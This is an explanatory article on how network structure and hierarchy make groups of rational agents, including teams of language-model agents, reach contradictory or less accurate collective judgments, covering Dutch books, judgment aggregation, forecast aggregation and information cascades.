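# How hierarchy and communication networks lead individually rational agents to collectively irrational outcomes

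## What it means for rational members to form an irrational group

A group is collectively irrational when its beliefs or choices contradict one another, or are worse than its members' combined evidence warrants. This can happen even when every member reasons well. Juries, company boards, research fields and teams of AI programs all have a structure. Some members hear from many others and some from few, some speak early and some late, and in a hierarchy some review, combine or overrule what the rest report. Because structure affects who learns what, two groups with equally sensible members and the same evidence can reach different answers.

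Philosophers study such problems in social epistemology, the theory of how other people help or hinder the pursuit of truth. Economists and political theorists study their own versions. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet calculated how likely a majority vote is to be right. In the 20th century Kenneth Arrow proved that reasonable ways of combining rational individual preferences can fail to produce a rational group preference. Game theorists of the same century described the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who each choose sensibly both do worse than if they had cooperated.

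The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes two main views of what it means for a group to believe something. On the summative view, a group believes a claim when all or nearly all of its members do. Margaret Gilbert and other collectivists object that people often say a committee believes something without supposing that most of its members do. For Gilbert, a group believes a claim when its members jointly commit to believing it as a body. Critics reply that this is acceptance, which is weaker than belief. Most of what follows doesn't depend on settling the dispute, because a group's verdict, forecast or report can be examined whichever view is right.

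### Coherent beliefs and the Dutch book

An agent has coherent beliefs when its degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability and it updates them by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The three basic axioms are that no probability is below zero, that a statement that must be true has probability 1, and that if two statements can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

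An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Dutch Book Arguments* shows what can happen to someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. A person believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its denial to degree 0.51. They would therefore consider 51 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and also for one that pays $1 if it is false. A bookmaker sells the person both tickets for $1.02. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer gets back $1 and loses two cents whatever happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own odds, that together guarantee a loss.

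Anyone whose betting odds violate the axioms is open to some Dutch book. With some restrictions on the allowed bets, anyone whose odds obey the axioms is not. As the encyclopedia's longer article on Dutch book arguments explains, the practical threat is limited because the agent can refuse to bet. A generous or careless bookmaker could even take the other side of the same bets and give the agent a certain gain. The bets are probably better read as exposing an inconsistency, since the person in the example values a certain dollar at $1.02.

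A similar argument applies to updating. If an agent's price for some payoff today differs from the price it expects to set after seeing new evidence, a bettor can trade with it now and again later for a guaranteed profit. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) bounds the agent's loss under a particular betting protocol with limited liability. If D is the distance between the two probability distributions being compared, on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest certain loss is D/(1+D) of the agent's initial wealth. At a distance of 0.25, that is a fifth of its wealth.

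Beliefs can be coherent without being accurate. A forecaster in the Sahara who gives rain a 90% chance every day, and no rain 10%, is coherent because the two probabilities add up to 100%, but is nearly always wrong.

### Three standards of group failure

That gap between coherence and accuracy matters for groups, because people complain about several different things when they call a group irrational.

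One way a group can be irrational is by contradicting itself. A panel may accept propositions that can't all be true, or publish probabilities that don't add up. This can happen even when every member is coherent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) describes systems whose components are each coherent but whose joint forecast is open to a Dutch book.

Another form of group irrationality is lost accuracy. It is measured against the full-pooling benchmark, the accuracy a group would reach if someone correctly combined all its private signals, which are pieces of evidence that only one agent has seen. For example, a committee might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 50% whatever its members have seen. Its forecast is consistent, but less accurate than it could be if the committee used what its members know.

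The remaining complaint is that the outcome depends on accidents of order or position. Suppose nine people hold equally strong signals, six for the right answer and three for the wrong one, and they announce their choices in turn. If the first two speakers hold wrong signals, every later speaker may sensibly follow them, which is an information cascade. In a different speaking order, the same nine signals can produce the right answer. A group may do tolerably well on average and still have this defect, because its answer can change with the speaking order even though the question stays the same.

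### Nine agents and one vote

A small numerical example lets us measure lost accuracy. Nine agents face a question with two possible answers, which are initially equally likely. Each agent has one signal that is right 70% of the time. The signals are independent, meaning that, given the true answer, one agent's error doesn't change the chance of another's. All nine vote according to their signals, and the majority wins.

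The vote is correct if at least five of the nine signals are correct. The chance of this is the sum of the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct signals. The chance of exactly k correct signals is the number of ways to choose k agents from nine, multiplied by 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) traces this formula to Condorcet.

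| Correct signals | Ways to choose them | Probability | Confidence that such a split justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 126 | 0.1715 | 70% |
| 6 of 9 | 84 | 0.2668 | 92.7% |
| 7 of 9 | 36 | 0.2668 | 98.6% |
| 8 of 9 | 9 | 0.1556 | 99.7% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 0.0404 | 99.95% |

The probabilities sum to 0.901. One agent alone is right 70% of the time, three agents voting together 78.4%, and all nine 90.1%.

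No rule for combining the nine signals is more accurate than simple majority, as Bayes' rule shows. Each signal for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each signal against divides them by the same amount. Starting from even odds, a five-to-four split leaves odds of 7 to 3 for the majority's answer, and wider splits favour it more strongly. The answer with more signals is therefore always more probable. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show more generally that with independent judgments and even prior odds, the most accurate rule weights each vote by log(p/(1−p)), where p is that voter's chance of being right. Nine voters with the same p get equal weights, so the rule reduces to simple majority. The full-pooling benchmark for this group is therefore 90.1%.

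Each condition matters. If the prior odds for one answer were 3 to 1, a five-to-four vote against it shouldn't overturn it, because 3 is more than the vote's likelihood ratio of 7/3. If voters differ in skill, their votes should be weighted. For five voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, Shapley and Grofman find that a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, compared with 90% for one of the best two deciding alone and 92.7% for a properly weighted vote. Majority rule can also fail when votes are dependent. In another of their examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong and nobody knows which one, so a unanimous vote is always mistaken.

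### The Independence Thesis

In the nine-agent vote, individual and group success go together. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) asked in *The Independence Thesis* whether they have to. The independence thesis is that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that irrational individuals can form rational groups. If both claims are true, good advice for a lone inquirer may be bad advice for a community, and vice versa.

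The model describes a community of scientists who repeatedly face the same choice. At each stage, every scientist picks an action from a fixed list, such as which theory to test or which treatment to give a patient, and gets a result whose value depends partly on chance. She observes only her own results and those of her neighbours in the network. A method is a rule that turns this record into probabilities for her next action. It succeeds if her chance of picking a best action approaches 1 as the stages go on. "Rational" here means reliable in the long run, which is different from being coherent, and the model does not specify what the scientists believe.

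Mayo-Wilson and colleagues then define four criteria, two for a single method and two for a collection of them:

- A method is *convergent in isolation* if it succeeds for a scientist who works alone.
- A method is *universally convergent* if it succeeds in any network, however badly the neighbours choose.
- A collection is *convergent in an isolated group* if everyone succeeds in any network that contains all of its methods and no others.
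- A collection is *group universally convergent* if its users succeed even with outsiders around, provided that an unbroken chain of fellow users links them.

Rational individuals can form an irrational group when each uses a method that works alone but can fail in a group. In one construction, a scientist at stage n picks the action with the best average so far, except that with probability 1/n^k she tries something else. The exponent k is the number of people whose results she sees, including herself. When she works alone, k is 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which guarantees that she tries every action infinitely often. Her estimates approach the true values while she experiments less and less often, so she converges on a best action.

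If she has one colleague who uses the same method, k is 2. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, so the experiments may stop. Suppose that over the first ten stages the best action yielded nothing, by bad luck, and a worse one yielded something. The chance that neither scientist ever tries the best action again is then at least (10/11)², or about 83%. Such a start has positive probability, so the pair can't be sure of converging.

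Mayo-Wilson and colleagues anticipate the objection that no rational scientist would experiment less just because a colleague moved in next door. The same rule in their model can be written so that a scientist's rate of experimenting depends on how much evidence she has seen relative to how much she has produced. Exploring less because more results are in doesn't look foolish. The problem is that both scientists do it at once, based on the same early results.

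In the opposite case, scientists whose methods are unreliable alone can form a group that converges on the best theory. Each scientist has a favourite theory, which she tries with probability 1/n, and otherwise she goes with whichever theory has done best so far. Alone, she tries her favourite first, never sees a reason to leave it, and may stay stuck with a bad theory forever. But if every theory is the favourite of at least one scientist in the community, someone keeps testing the best one. Her neighbours see the results and adopt it, then their neighbours do, and so on through the network.

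Rational members can form an irrational group only if "rational" means that each member's method succeeds in isolation. If every member's method is universally convergent, meaning that it succeeds in every network, the group always converges too, because the group is itself one of those networks. Many respectable methods succeed in isolation but are not universally convergent. One is a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the agent chooses actions in proportion to the total payoff it has seen from each. If enough stubborn neighbours keep repeating one bad action, that action's total will outweigh the others.

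Universal convergence offers limited reassurance because it guarantees only what happens as time goes to infinity. Nine agents who have one signal each and must decide the same day can fall well short of 90.1% without violating any of the four criteria.

### Doubts about irrational members

The pet-theory example proves that irrational members can form a successful group, but Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, think people should be slow to believe that real groups succeed this way. If members were making systematic errors, it would be quite a coincidence for those errors to keep helping everyone else. Rich and Liu also point out that social scientists usually try hard to find some sense in which puzzling behaviour is rational before they call it irrational, and that this habit has taught them a lot. Rich and Liu don't have the same doubts about rational members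 forming a failing group, because nobody has a general reason to expect separate individual choices to add up to the good of the group.

Rich and Liu's test case is people who stick to their own evidence during a cascade. On the standard analysis, these people are irrational and the group benefits from their mistake. Rich and Liu simulated ten agents who guess in turn, each with a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time. If the third agent reports her own signal instead of weighing it against the earlier guesses, her accuracy drops from 74% to 67%, but agents five to ten each gain two or three percentage points. Their combined gain is about 14 points, twice her loss, so her choice looks more like a favour to the others than bad reasoning.

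Doing others a favour can be rational if they return it. When the same people play repeatedly and take turns in the third seat, the situation has the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Rich and Liu calculate that mutual cooperation can be stable if the chance of another round is at least 0.4. They acknowledge that free riders are hard to punish, because when an agent agrees with the crowd, the others often can't tell whether she ignored her own signal or had a matching one. Punishing free riders is even harder in large groups.

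This doesn't affect the theorems of Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, which are about what is possible. But it does suggest asking whose goals are being used to judge any supposed real example irrational. A scientist who clings to a pet theory because she wants the credit for it may be planning her career well even though she is seeking the truth poorly. Rich and Liu argue convincingly for examining goals first, but their account of cascades only sketches possible explanations, and they haven't shown that people in experiments hold out for these reasons.

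### Network shapes and language-model agents

A communication network is the pattern of who can observe or send messages to whom. The table compares a few common network shapes, each with nine agents. Links run both ways, and the last column gives the number of steps a message needs between the two agents who are furthest apart.

| Shape | Who is linked | Links | Longest route |
|---|---|---|---|
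| Ring | Each agent with two neighbours | 9 | 4 |
| Star | One hub with the other eight, who have no links to one another | 8 | 2 |
| Complete network | Everyone with everyone | 36 | 1 |
| Tree | One agent at the top, two below, three under each of those | 8 | 4 |

Links can also run in only one direction. In a chain, each agent sees what earlier agents said but nothing from later ones, so the first answers without input from the others and the last has the most information. A hierarchy is usually pictured as a tree in which reports travel only upward.

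Engineers now build such networks from language-model agents, which are large language models that act, exchange messages and often use tools. *RADAR* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, its role, a state that holds its accumulated knowledge and earlier interactions, and tools such as web search or a code compiler. An agent receives other agents' answers as text in its prompt, alongside the task. A team is a set of these agents plus a list of whose output goes into whose prompt. *ST-EVO* (2026) classifies existing systems by the shape of their network, with the software-writing systems MetaGPT and ChatDev as chains and Microsoft's AutoGen as a star.

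A group's official structure may not match how its members actually communicate. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Officially, the team was a star network, with one lead assigning work to 999 helpers. But all the agents could also read and write in a shared database, where they claimed tasks and left notes, so any agent could communicate with any other.

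The members of such teams are not necessarily coherent themselves. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the model GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related forecasting questions for each of 100 stock-days (one stock on one date). On 48 of the stock-days, a bettor could have locked in a profit of at least 0.1% of the money staked, and on six of them at least 1%. These inconsistencies are small, but they mean that a team's contradictory answer could come from the agents themselves as well as from how they are connected. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the related worry that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into bad outcomes for the whole system.

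A structural effect is the change in a group's outcome when its structure changes but its members and evidence stay the same. Changing only the structure is hard with people, because nobody can give the same jury the same trial twice, but it is fairly easy with software. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compares five arrangements of the same agents, including a chain, a tree of 15 agents in layers of eight, four, two and one, and a baseline in which the agents don't communicate. All five use the same sampling settings, maximum answer length and final vote-counting rule.

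## How coherent estimates combine into a contradictory group belief

Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. All three judges apply this rule correctly but disagree about the facts.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
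| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the court takes a majority vote on every question, it finds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant isn't liable. None of the judges holds that combination of views. The example comes from Kornhauser and Sager. List and Pettit (2002) use it in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* to introduce what they call the discursive dilemma, which can affect any group that votes on connected questions.

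The contradiction arises because the two majorities are different pairs of judges. Judges 1 and 3 believe there was a contract, and judges 2 and 3 believe the defendant broke it. Only judge 3 believes both, and one vote out of three isn't enough to find the defendant liable.

In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can afford the loss. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each point has a two-to-one majority behind it, so a group that voted on the points and drew the conclusion that follows would approve a sacrifice that every member opposes.

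The votes can take place months apart. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September against cutting anything else. If it has also ruled out borrowing, it can't keep all its promises, even though a sincere majority backed each one.

### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine judgments, and List and Pettit prove that a large family of procedures has the same weakness. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its denial. Each person's judgments are complete (she accepts every proposition or its denial), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from the things she accepts). The theorem places three conditions on the procedure that turns these judgments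 into the group's:

- *Universal domain*: it works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if two members swap their judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure that meets all three conditions always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

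The case of the three judges shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the court accepts a proposition can depend only on how many judges support it. "There was a contract", "the defendant broke it" and "it is not the case that both are true" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept that there was a contract and the defendant broke it. That implies there was a contract, which the court has rejected.

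The argument extends to any larger odd group if members are added in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither. In an even group, members can split equally over "P and Q", so the procedure must yield either both the proposition and its denial or neither. In a 2004 companion paper, List and Pettit compare the result with Arrow's theorem on preferences. The dilemma concerns judgments about what is true, so it can arise even in a group whose members all want the same thing.

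### Ways out and their costs

A group can escape the dilemma by giving up one of the conditions. Systematicity is the easiest to question, and List and Pettit concede that it is demanding. A court could vote only on the premises, which are whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, and deduce the verdict. It would then hold the defendant liable although two of the three judges disagree. The members must also agree on which questions are the premises, and someone who is surer about the verdict than about the facts might reasonably reason backwards from it.

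Alternatively, the court could vote only on the conclusion and find the defendant not liable. That respects the majority's view of the verdict, but the court then cannot give an explanation that most judges support, because most think there was a contract and most think the defendant broke it. This is a serious problem for courts, public bodies and promotion committees, which usually have to give reasons.

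The two procedures also lead to different mistakes. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of being right about each fact, independently of the other judges and of the other fact. When the defendant is liable, voting on the premises gives the right verdict 61.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for voting on the conclusion. But when there was a contract and no breach, voting on the premises wrongly holds the defendant liable 16.9% of the time, compared with 11.4% for voting on the conclusion. The better choice depends partly on which mistake the court most wants to avoid.

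Giving up anonymity means letting some members, such as a board of directors, settle the group's view when the votes conflict. This works, but the other members lose some of their say.

Universal domain matters less if members' views are similar enough. Suppose the members can line up from left to right so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose judgments are consistent, so the majority's judgments are consistent too. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring members closer to such an arrangement, though this is not guaranteed.

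A group can also leave some questions open. With k questions, it stays consistent if it accepts only propositions that more than (k−1)/k of its members support. For nine people and the three questions in the contract case, that means at least seven votes. At most two members then reject each accepted proposition, so at most six reject any of them, and at least three accept everything the group accepts. Because those members' views are consistent, the group's are too. However, a group using this rule may rarely decide anything.

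### Averages and medians

A group can still contradict itself when its members give numerical estimates instead of yes-or-no votes. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) describe three experts who each estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output (GDP). GDP must equal the product of the other two, and each expert's estimates satisfy this rule.

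| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

A panel that published either the averages or the medians would contradict itself, because neither set follows the rule. The averages imply a GDP of 3,090 billion euros (103,000 times 30 million), which differs from the average GDP estimate by about 74 billion. The medians imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, which differs from the median GDP estimate by 144 billion.

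Averaging fails here because the rule involves multiplication. If the rule instead made one quantity the sum of two others, the averages would satisfy it whenever the individual estimates did. The laws of probability consist of sums and limits that averaging also preserves, so an average of coherent forecasts is coherent.

If each of the three judges is completely certain, their average probabilities are two-thirds for a contract, two-thirds for a breach and one-third for both. These numbers are still coherent, because two events that each have a probability of two-thirds must both occur with a probability of at least one-third. The contradiction appears only when the court rounds each number to a yes or a no.

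Averaging can still lose information about how events are related. Suppose two forecasters agree that two events are independent. One gives each event a 20% chance, and therefore a 4% chance that both happen. The other gives each an 80% chance, and therefore a 64% chance that both happen. Averaging their estimates gives 50% for each event and 34% for both. These averages are coherent, but they don't match the forecasters' shared belief in independence, which would require 25% for both.

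A more practical difficulty is that everyone has to answer every question. Teams often exist precisely so that their members don't have to.

### When each agent answers part of a question

Anany Kotawala's *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* studies AI systems that divide a forecast among specialist agents and combine their answers. In one test, the question was which kind of AI startup would have the largest US stock-market launch in 2026: infrastructure, model labs, applications or other. Four language models each received one of these outcomes as a yes-or-no question, without being told about the other three. Their probability estimates were 39%, 73%, 67% and 71%.

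Each answer is coherent on its own, because a model that gives its outcome 73% can give everything else 27%. But exactly one of the four outcomes will happen, so the four probabilities should add up to 1, and they add up to 2.50. Three of the models each give their own outcome a probability above 50%. The system as a whole is open to a Dutch book. At prices that match its probabilities, it would pay $2.50 for a set of four tickets, one on each outcome, and collect $1 from the winning ticket, for a certain loss of $1.50.

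Kotawala measures the contradiction by the compositional residual, the distance between the assembled forecast and the nearest coherent one. To find the nearest coherent forecast here, divide the excess of 1.50 equally among the four outcomes and subtract 0.375 from each. The result is 1.5%, 35.5%, 29.5% and 33.5%, which adds up to 100%. The distance between the two forecasts is the square root of the summed squared changes:

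√(4 × 0.375²) = 1.50/√4 = 0.75

A coherent forecast has a residual of zero. For m mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility, the residual is the gap between the sum of their probabilities and 1, divided by √m, provided that correcting every probability by the same amount to close the gap leaves none below zero.

Kotawala also proves when this failure is possible. If the system takes each answer from a single agent, the agents' individual coherence guarantees that the combined answers are coherent only when no logical constraint connects questions that different agents answer. For example, if one agent forecasts rain in Paris and another forecasts an election in Brazil, their answers can't contradict each other, because any coherent answer to one question is compatible with any coherent answer to the other.

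Now suppose a constraint does connect the agents' questions. Then some combination of answers satisfies every agent's own constraints but violates the shared one. If each agent gives its part of that combination, the assembled forecast is incoherent even though every agent is coherent.

The size of the contradiction depends on how much the agents disagree. Suppose one agent gives rain 60% and no rain 40%, while another gives 80% and 20%. The system picks an agent at random for each question. Half the time, both answers come from the same agent and add up to 100%. Otherwise they add up to 80% or 120%. For two complementary statements like these, the expected squared residual in Kotawala's formula is half the sum of the variances of the agents' answers, which is 0.01 here.

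Averaging complete forecasts would prevent the contradiction, but every agent would have to estimate every outcome. With four agents and four outcomes, the system would need 16 answers instead of four, and the agents would no longer be specialists.

### How often language models contradict one another

To see how often this happens, Kotawala used 469 sets of connected questions, 67 of them from the prediction market Polymarket. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B answered the questions. Kotawala first adjusted each model's answers to make them coherent across the whole set, then chose a model at random to supply the answer to each question. Kotawala made these random choices four times per set, which gave 1,876 combined forecasts. Because each model's own answers were coherent, any contradiction in a combined forecast had to come from mixing answers from different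 models.

| Relation between the questions | What coherence requires | Forecasts with a positive residual |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one outcome happens | The probabilities add up to 1 | 94% |
| One statement denies the other | The two probabilities add up to 1 | 66% |
| C means "A or B" | C is at least as probable as either, and at most as probable as their sum | 43% |
| C means "A and B" | C is at most as probable as either, and at least as probable as their sum minus 1 | 33% |

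Contradictions are rarer in the last two rows because coherence allows a range of values there rather than requiring an exact total. The figure for denials would also be higher if different models always answered the two questions. With four models assigned at random, the same model answers both a quarter of the time.

These percentages include even tiny contradictions. The average residual was 0.118 for exclusive outcomes and 0.058 for "A and B". Both are far below the 0.75 in the stock-market example, which was the worst of 100 cases in a separate test. The observed squared residuals were within 7% of Kotawala's prediction for three of the four relations and 17% below it for "A and B".

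Differences between the models explain only part of the result. When Kotawala replaced the four models with four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, 22% to 60% of the average residual remained, depending on the relation. Stronger models made the contradictions smaller but no rarer. A panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had a positive residual on 97.8% of forecasts with exclusive outcomes, slightly more than the first panel's 94%, but the average residual fell from 0.118 to 0.072.

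Random assignment is an artificial way to run a team, so Kotawala also let Claude Haiku 4.5 choose a specialist for each outcome and write that specialist's instructions. On 20 questions, this cut the average residual from 0.231 to 0.113, but every assembled forecast was still incoherent.

Whether these contradictions cost money depends on how people use the forecasts. Kotawala simulated a bettor who divides a stake among the possible outcomes in proportion to the system's numbers. Over 1,770 bets with known results, the bettor's logarithmic growth was 0.115 nats per bet lower with the assembled forecasts than with the repaired ones. Using the repaired forecasts therefore multiplied the bettor's money by an extra factor of about 1.12 per bet.

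That average counts 518 bets as zero because they didn't have exactly one winning outcome. On the other 1,252, the loss averaged 0.168 nats. When the bettor made the numbers coherent before betting, it fell to 0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero. The contradictions therefore do the most harm when someone acts on the raw numbers. Even then, the half of the forecasts with the smallest residuals caused no measurable loss.

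### Three remedies that fall short

Kotawala tried three ways to get language models to fix the problem themselves, all on questions with mutually exclusive outcomes. The first gave each specialist web search results, and the second gave each specialist the full set of outcomes. In the third, another language model received all the answers and tried to make them coherent.

| Remedy | Questions | Average residual before | Average residual after | Still above 0.05 | Made worse |
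|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 30 | 0.260 | 0.283 | 87% | 20 |
| Prompt with all outcomes | 30 | 0.260 | 0.066 | 53% | 5 |
| Model that combines answers | 100 | 0.214 | 0.028 | 15% | 7 |

The last two removed most of the average contradiction, but they don't guarantee coherence, because many forecasts stayed incoherent and some became worse.

Search made the group's probabilities more contradictory on average. For example, on a question about the world's population in mid-2027, each specialist judged a different population range. They all found United Nations estimates of about 8.1 to 8.2 billion, and each gave its own range a probability of roughly 70%, which raised the total to 222%. The added evidence made every specialist more confident, but none of them could see the probabilities the others had given.

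Showing specialists all the possible outcomes helps more than reminding them that the probabilities must add up to 1. In a separate test on 100 questions, listing the outcomes cut the average residual from 0.235 to 0.090. Adding an explicit instruction about the sum lowered it only to 0.081, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This makes sense because each specialist can have a complete forecast that adds up to 1 and still disagree with the others about how to divide the probability among the outcomes.

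A language model can solve the problem if it oversees the whole forecast. Kotawala made GPT-5.5 the planner, with tools to question the specialists repeatedly and submit a final answer. It produced coherent forecasts in all 200 trials, but it needed 6.5 to 7 times as many specialist calls as asking about each outcome once. Claude Haiku 4.5 came close in the same role, with nearly five times as many calls.

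### Repair and accuracy

Kotawala repairs the assembled forecast by projection, which replaces it with the nearest coherent one, as in the subtraction of 0.375 above. If the subtraction would push a probability below zero, projection sets it to zero and spreads the remaining adjustment over the other outcomes. For statements of the form "A and B" or "A or B", it adjusts the numbers repeatedly until they satisfy every constraint. Projection takes about a millisecond and needs no further answers from the specialists.

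Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison with the three remedies favours projection, because projection is given the exact constraint while the language models have to infer it from text. If a planner's notes never state how the questions are connected, someone has to work out the connection before projection can be used.

If the true probabilities satisfy the constraints, projection reduces a forecast's squared distance from them by at least the square of the residual. In the stock-market example, that is a reduction of at least 0.56. On questions with known results, Kotawala found that projection lowered the average squared error for three of the four relations. For the fourth, "A or B", the error rose slightly, though the change could be chance. Some recorded results for "A or B" broke the assumed logical rule, and projection can make a forecast worse when the rule doesn't fit the facts.

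A coherent forecast can still be badly wrong. In the stock-market example, projection gives the first outcome a probability of 1.5%. Dividing each of the original numbers by 2.50 would also make the total 100%, but would give that outcome 15.6%, about ten times as much. Choosing between these two coherent forecasts requires evidence about AI companies. Projection uses only the four numbers and the constraint, so it would adjust all four answers by the same amount even if one specialist had read a company's filing and the other three were guessing.

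## How agents who watch each other's choices lose information

The specialists in the forecasting tests contradicted one another partly because none of them could see the others' answers. But when agents can see earlier choices, one who sensibly copies them reveals none of her own evidence, so the agents after her learn nothing from watching her. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that this can lead a long line of rational agents to repeat the same mistake.

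### A lead of two

Suppose the nine agents from the earlier voting example choose between A and B one at a time instead of all at once, with the same 70% signals and even starting odds. Each agent sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. She wants only to be right herself, and when the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own signal.

The first agent has only her own signal, so she follows it, and the second agent can infer her signal from her choice. If his own signal matches hers, he chooses the same answer. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel out and he follows his own. Either way, his choice reveals his signal.

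If the first two choices differ, the third agent is in the same position as the first. But if both are A, the odds for A are (7/3)², or 49 to 9. A signal for B would divide those odds by 7/3 and leave them at 7 to 3 in favour of A, so she chooses A whatever her signal is. The fourth agent knows this and learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same odds of 49 to 9, so he chooses A too, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, and it starts as soon as one answer is two choices ahead.

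The first two signals are both right with probability 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. After a split, the next two agents start afresh with the same chances. The probability that a cascade is wrong is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 15.5%

however long the line is. Cascades also start early. The chance that none has begun after eight choices is 0.42⁴, or about 3%.

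When the nine agents choose in turn, the last one is right 84.0% of the time, and so is the majority of their nine choices. Pooling all nine signals would give the right answer 90.1% of the time. The gap grows with group size, because pooling 101 signals would give the right answer more than 99.99% of the time, while agents who choose in turn never do better than 84.5%.

Each agent in the cascade has the right level of confidence. An agent whose signal disagrees with the crowd correctly thinks the crowd has a 70% chance of being right. Someone who counted a hundred identical choices as a hundred pieces of evidence would be mistaken, because only the first few choices contain any.

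How undecided agents choose has a surprisingly large effect on accuracy. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory using a version in which undecided agents toss a coin. When the second agent's signal disagrees with the first agent's choice, he therefore copies that choice half the time. This makes two matching choices weaker evidence, but they are still enough to start a cascade. If each signal is right 70% of the time, the eventual cascade is right only 75.3% of the time, not much better than one agent alone. The second agent would lose nothing by following his own signal instead, since both answers look equally good to him, and late agents would be nine percentage points more accurate.

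Information is lost here because a choice between A and B shows only which option an agent thinks is more likely to be right, not how likely she thinks it is. If each agent announced a probability instead, the third would say 92.7% for A with an A signal and 70% with a B signal. Everyone after her could work out which signal she had, so no cascade would form. A wide range of options doesn't always prevent a cascade, though. In Banerjee's model, the right answer is a point between 0 and 1, and only choosing that exact point earns a reward. Some agents have no signal, and the rest have one that is either exactly right or pure noise, without knowing which. An agent who moved slightly away from an earlier choice would miss the reward if that choice was right, so she either copies it or abandons it completely.

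### How cascades break, and how they start too soon

An agent with an unusually accurate signal can break a cascade. In the example, her signal has to outweigh odds of 49 to 9, so it must be right more than 84.5% of the time.

Much weaker public evidence can still have an effect. Suppose a thousand agents have chosen A, and someone publishes one additional signal, also right 70% of the time, that favours B. The odds for A fall from 49:9 to 7:3. The next agent with a signal for B finds the evidence balanced and follows her signal, so her choice is informative again. Bikhchandani and colleagues call cascades fragile for this reason. If the right answer can change over time, old choices also lose their value as evidence, and eventually someone goes back to using her own signal.

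But publishing the same kind of evidence too early can hurt the group. If a public signal that is right 71% of the time comes out before anyone chooses, it outweighs the first agent's 70% signal. She and everyone after her follow it, so each agent is right 71% of the time. The first two agents gain one percentage point each, but without the announcement the third would have been right 78.4% of the time, and later agents up to 84.5%.

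A first agent whose signal is right 71% of the time does the same damage, because everyone copies her. If she chose second, no cascade would start immediately. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some courts today, including US Navy courts, use a similar order. This order makes sense if senior judges are only slightly better informed, but if the first agent were always right, copying her would be ideal.

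### People break cascades more often

People in experiments follow the crowd less than this theory predicts. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) paid participants to guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each participant saw a private draw from the urn before guessing. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early draws favored one urn strongly enough. However, participants whose own draw contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

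In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran much longer sequences of 20 or 40 decisions, with signals that were right five-ninths or two-thirds of the time. A cascade formed in all 322 sequences, and someone broke it in 297 of them. In 84% of the breaks, the person who broke away had a signal against the cascade, so a break is evidence that later participants can learn from. When a cascade collapsed and another formed on the opposite answer, the switch was more often from wrong to right than the reverse.

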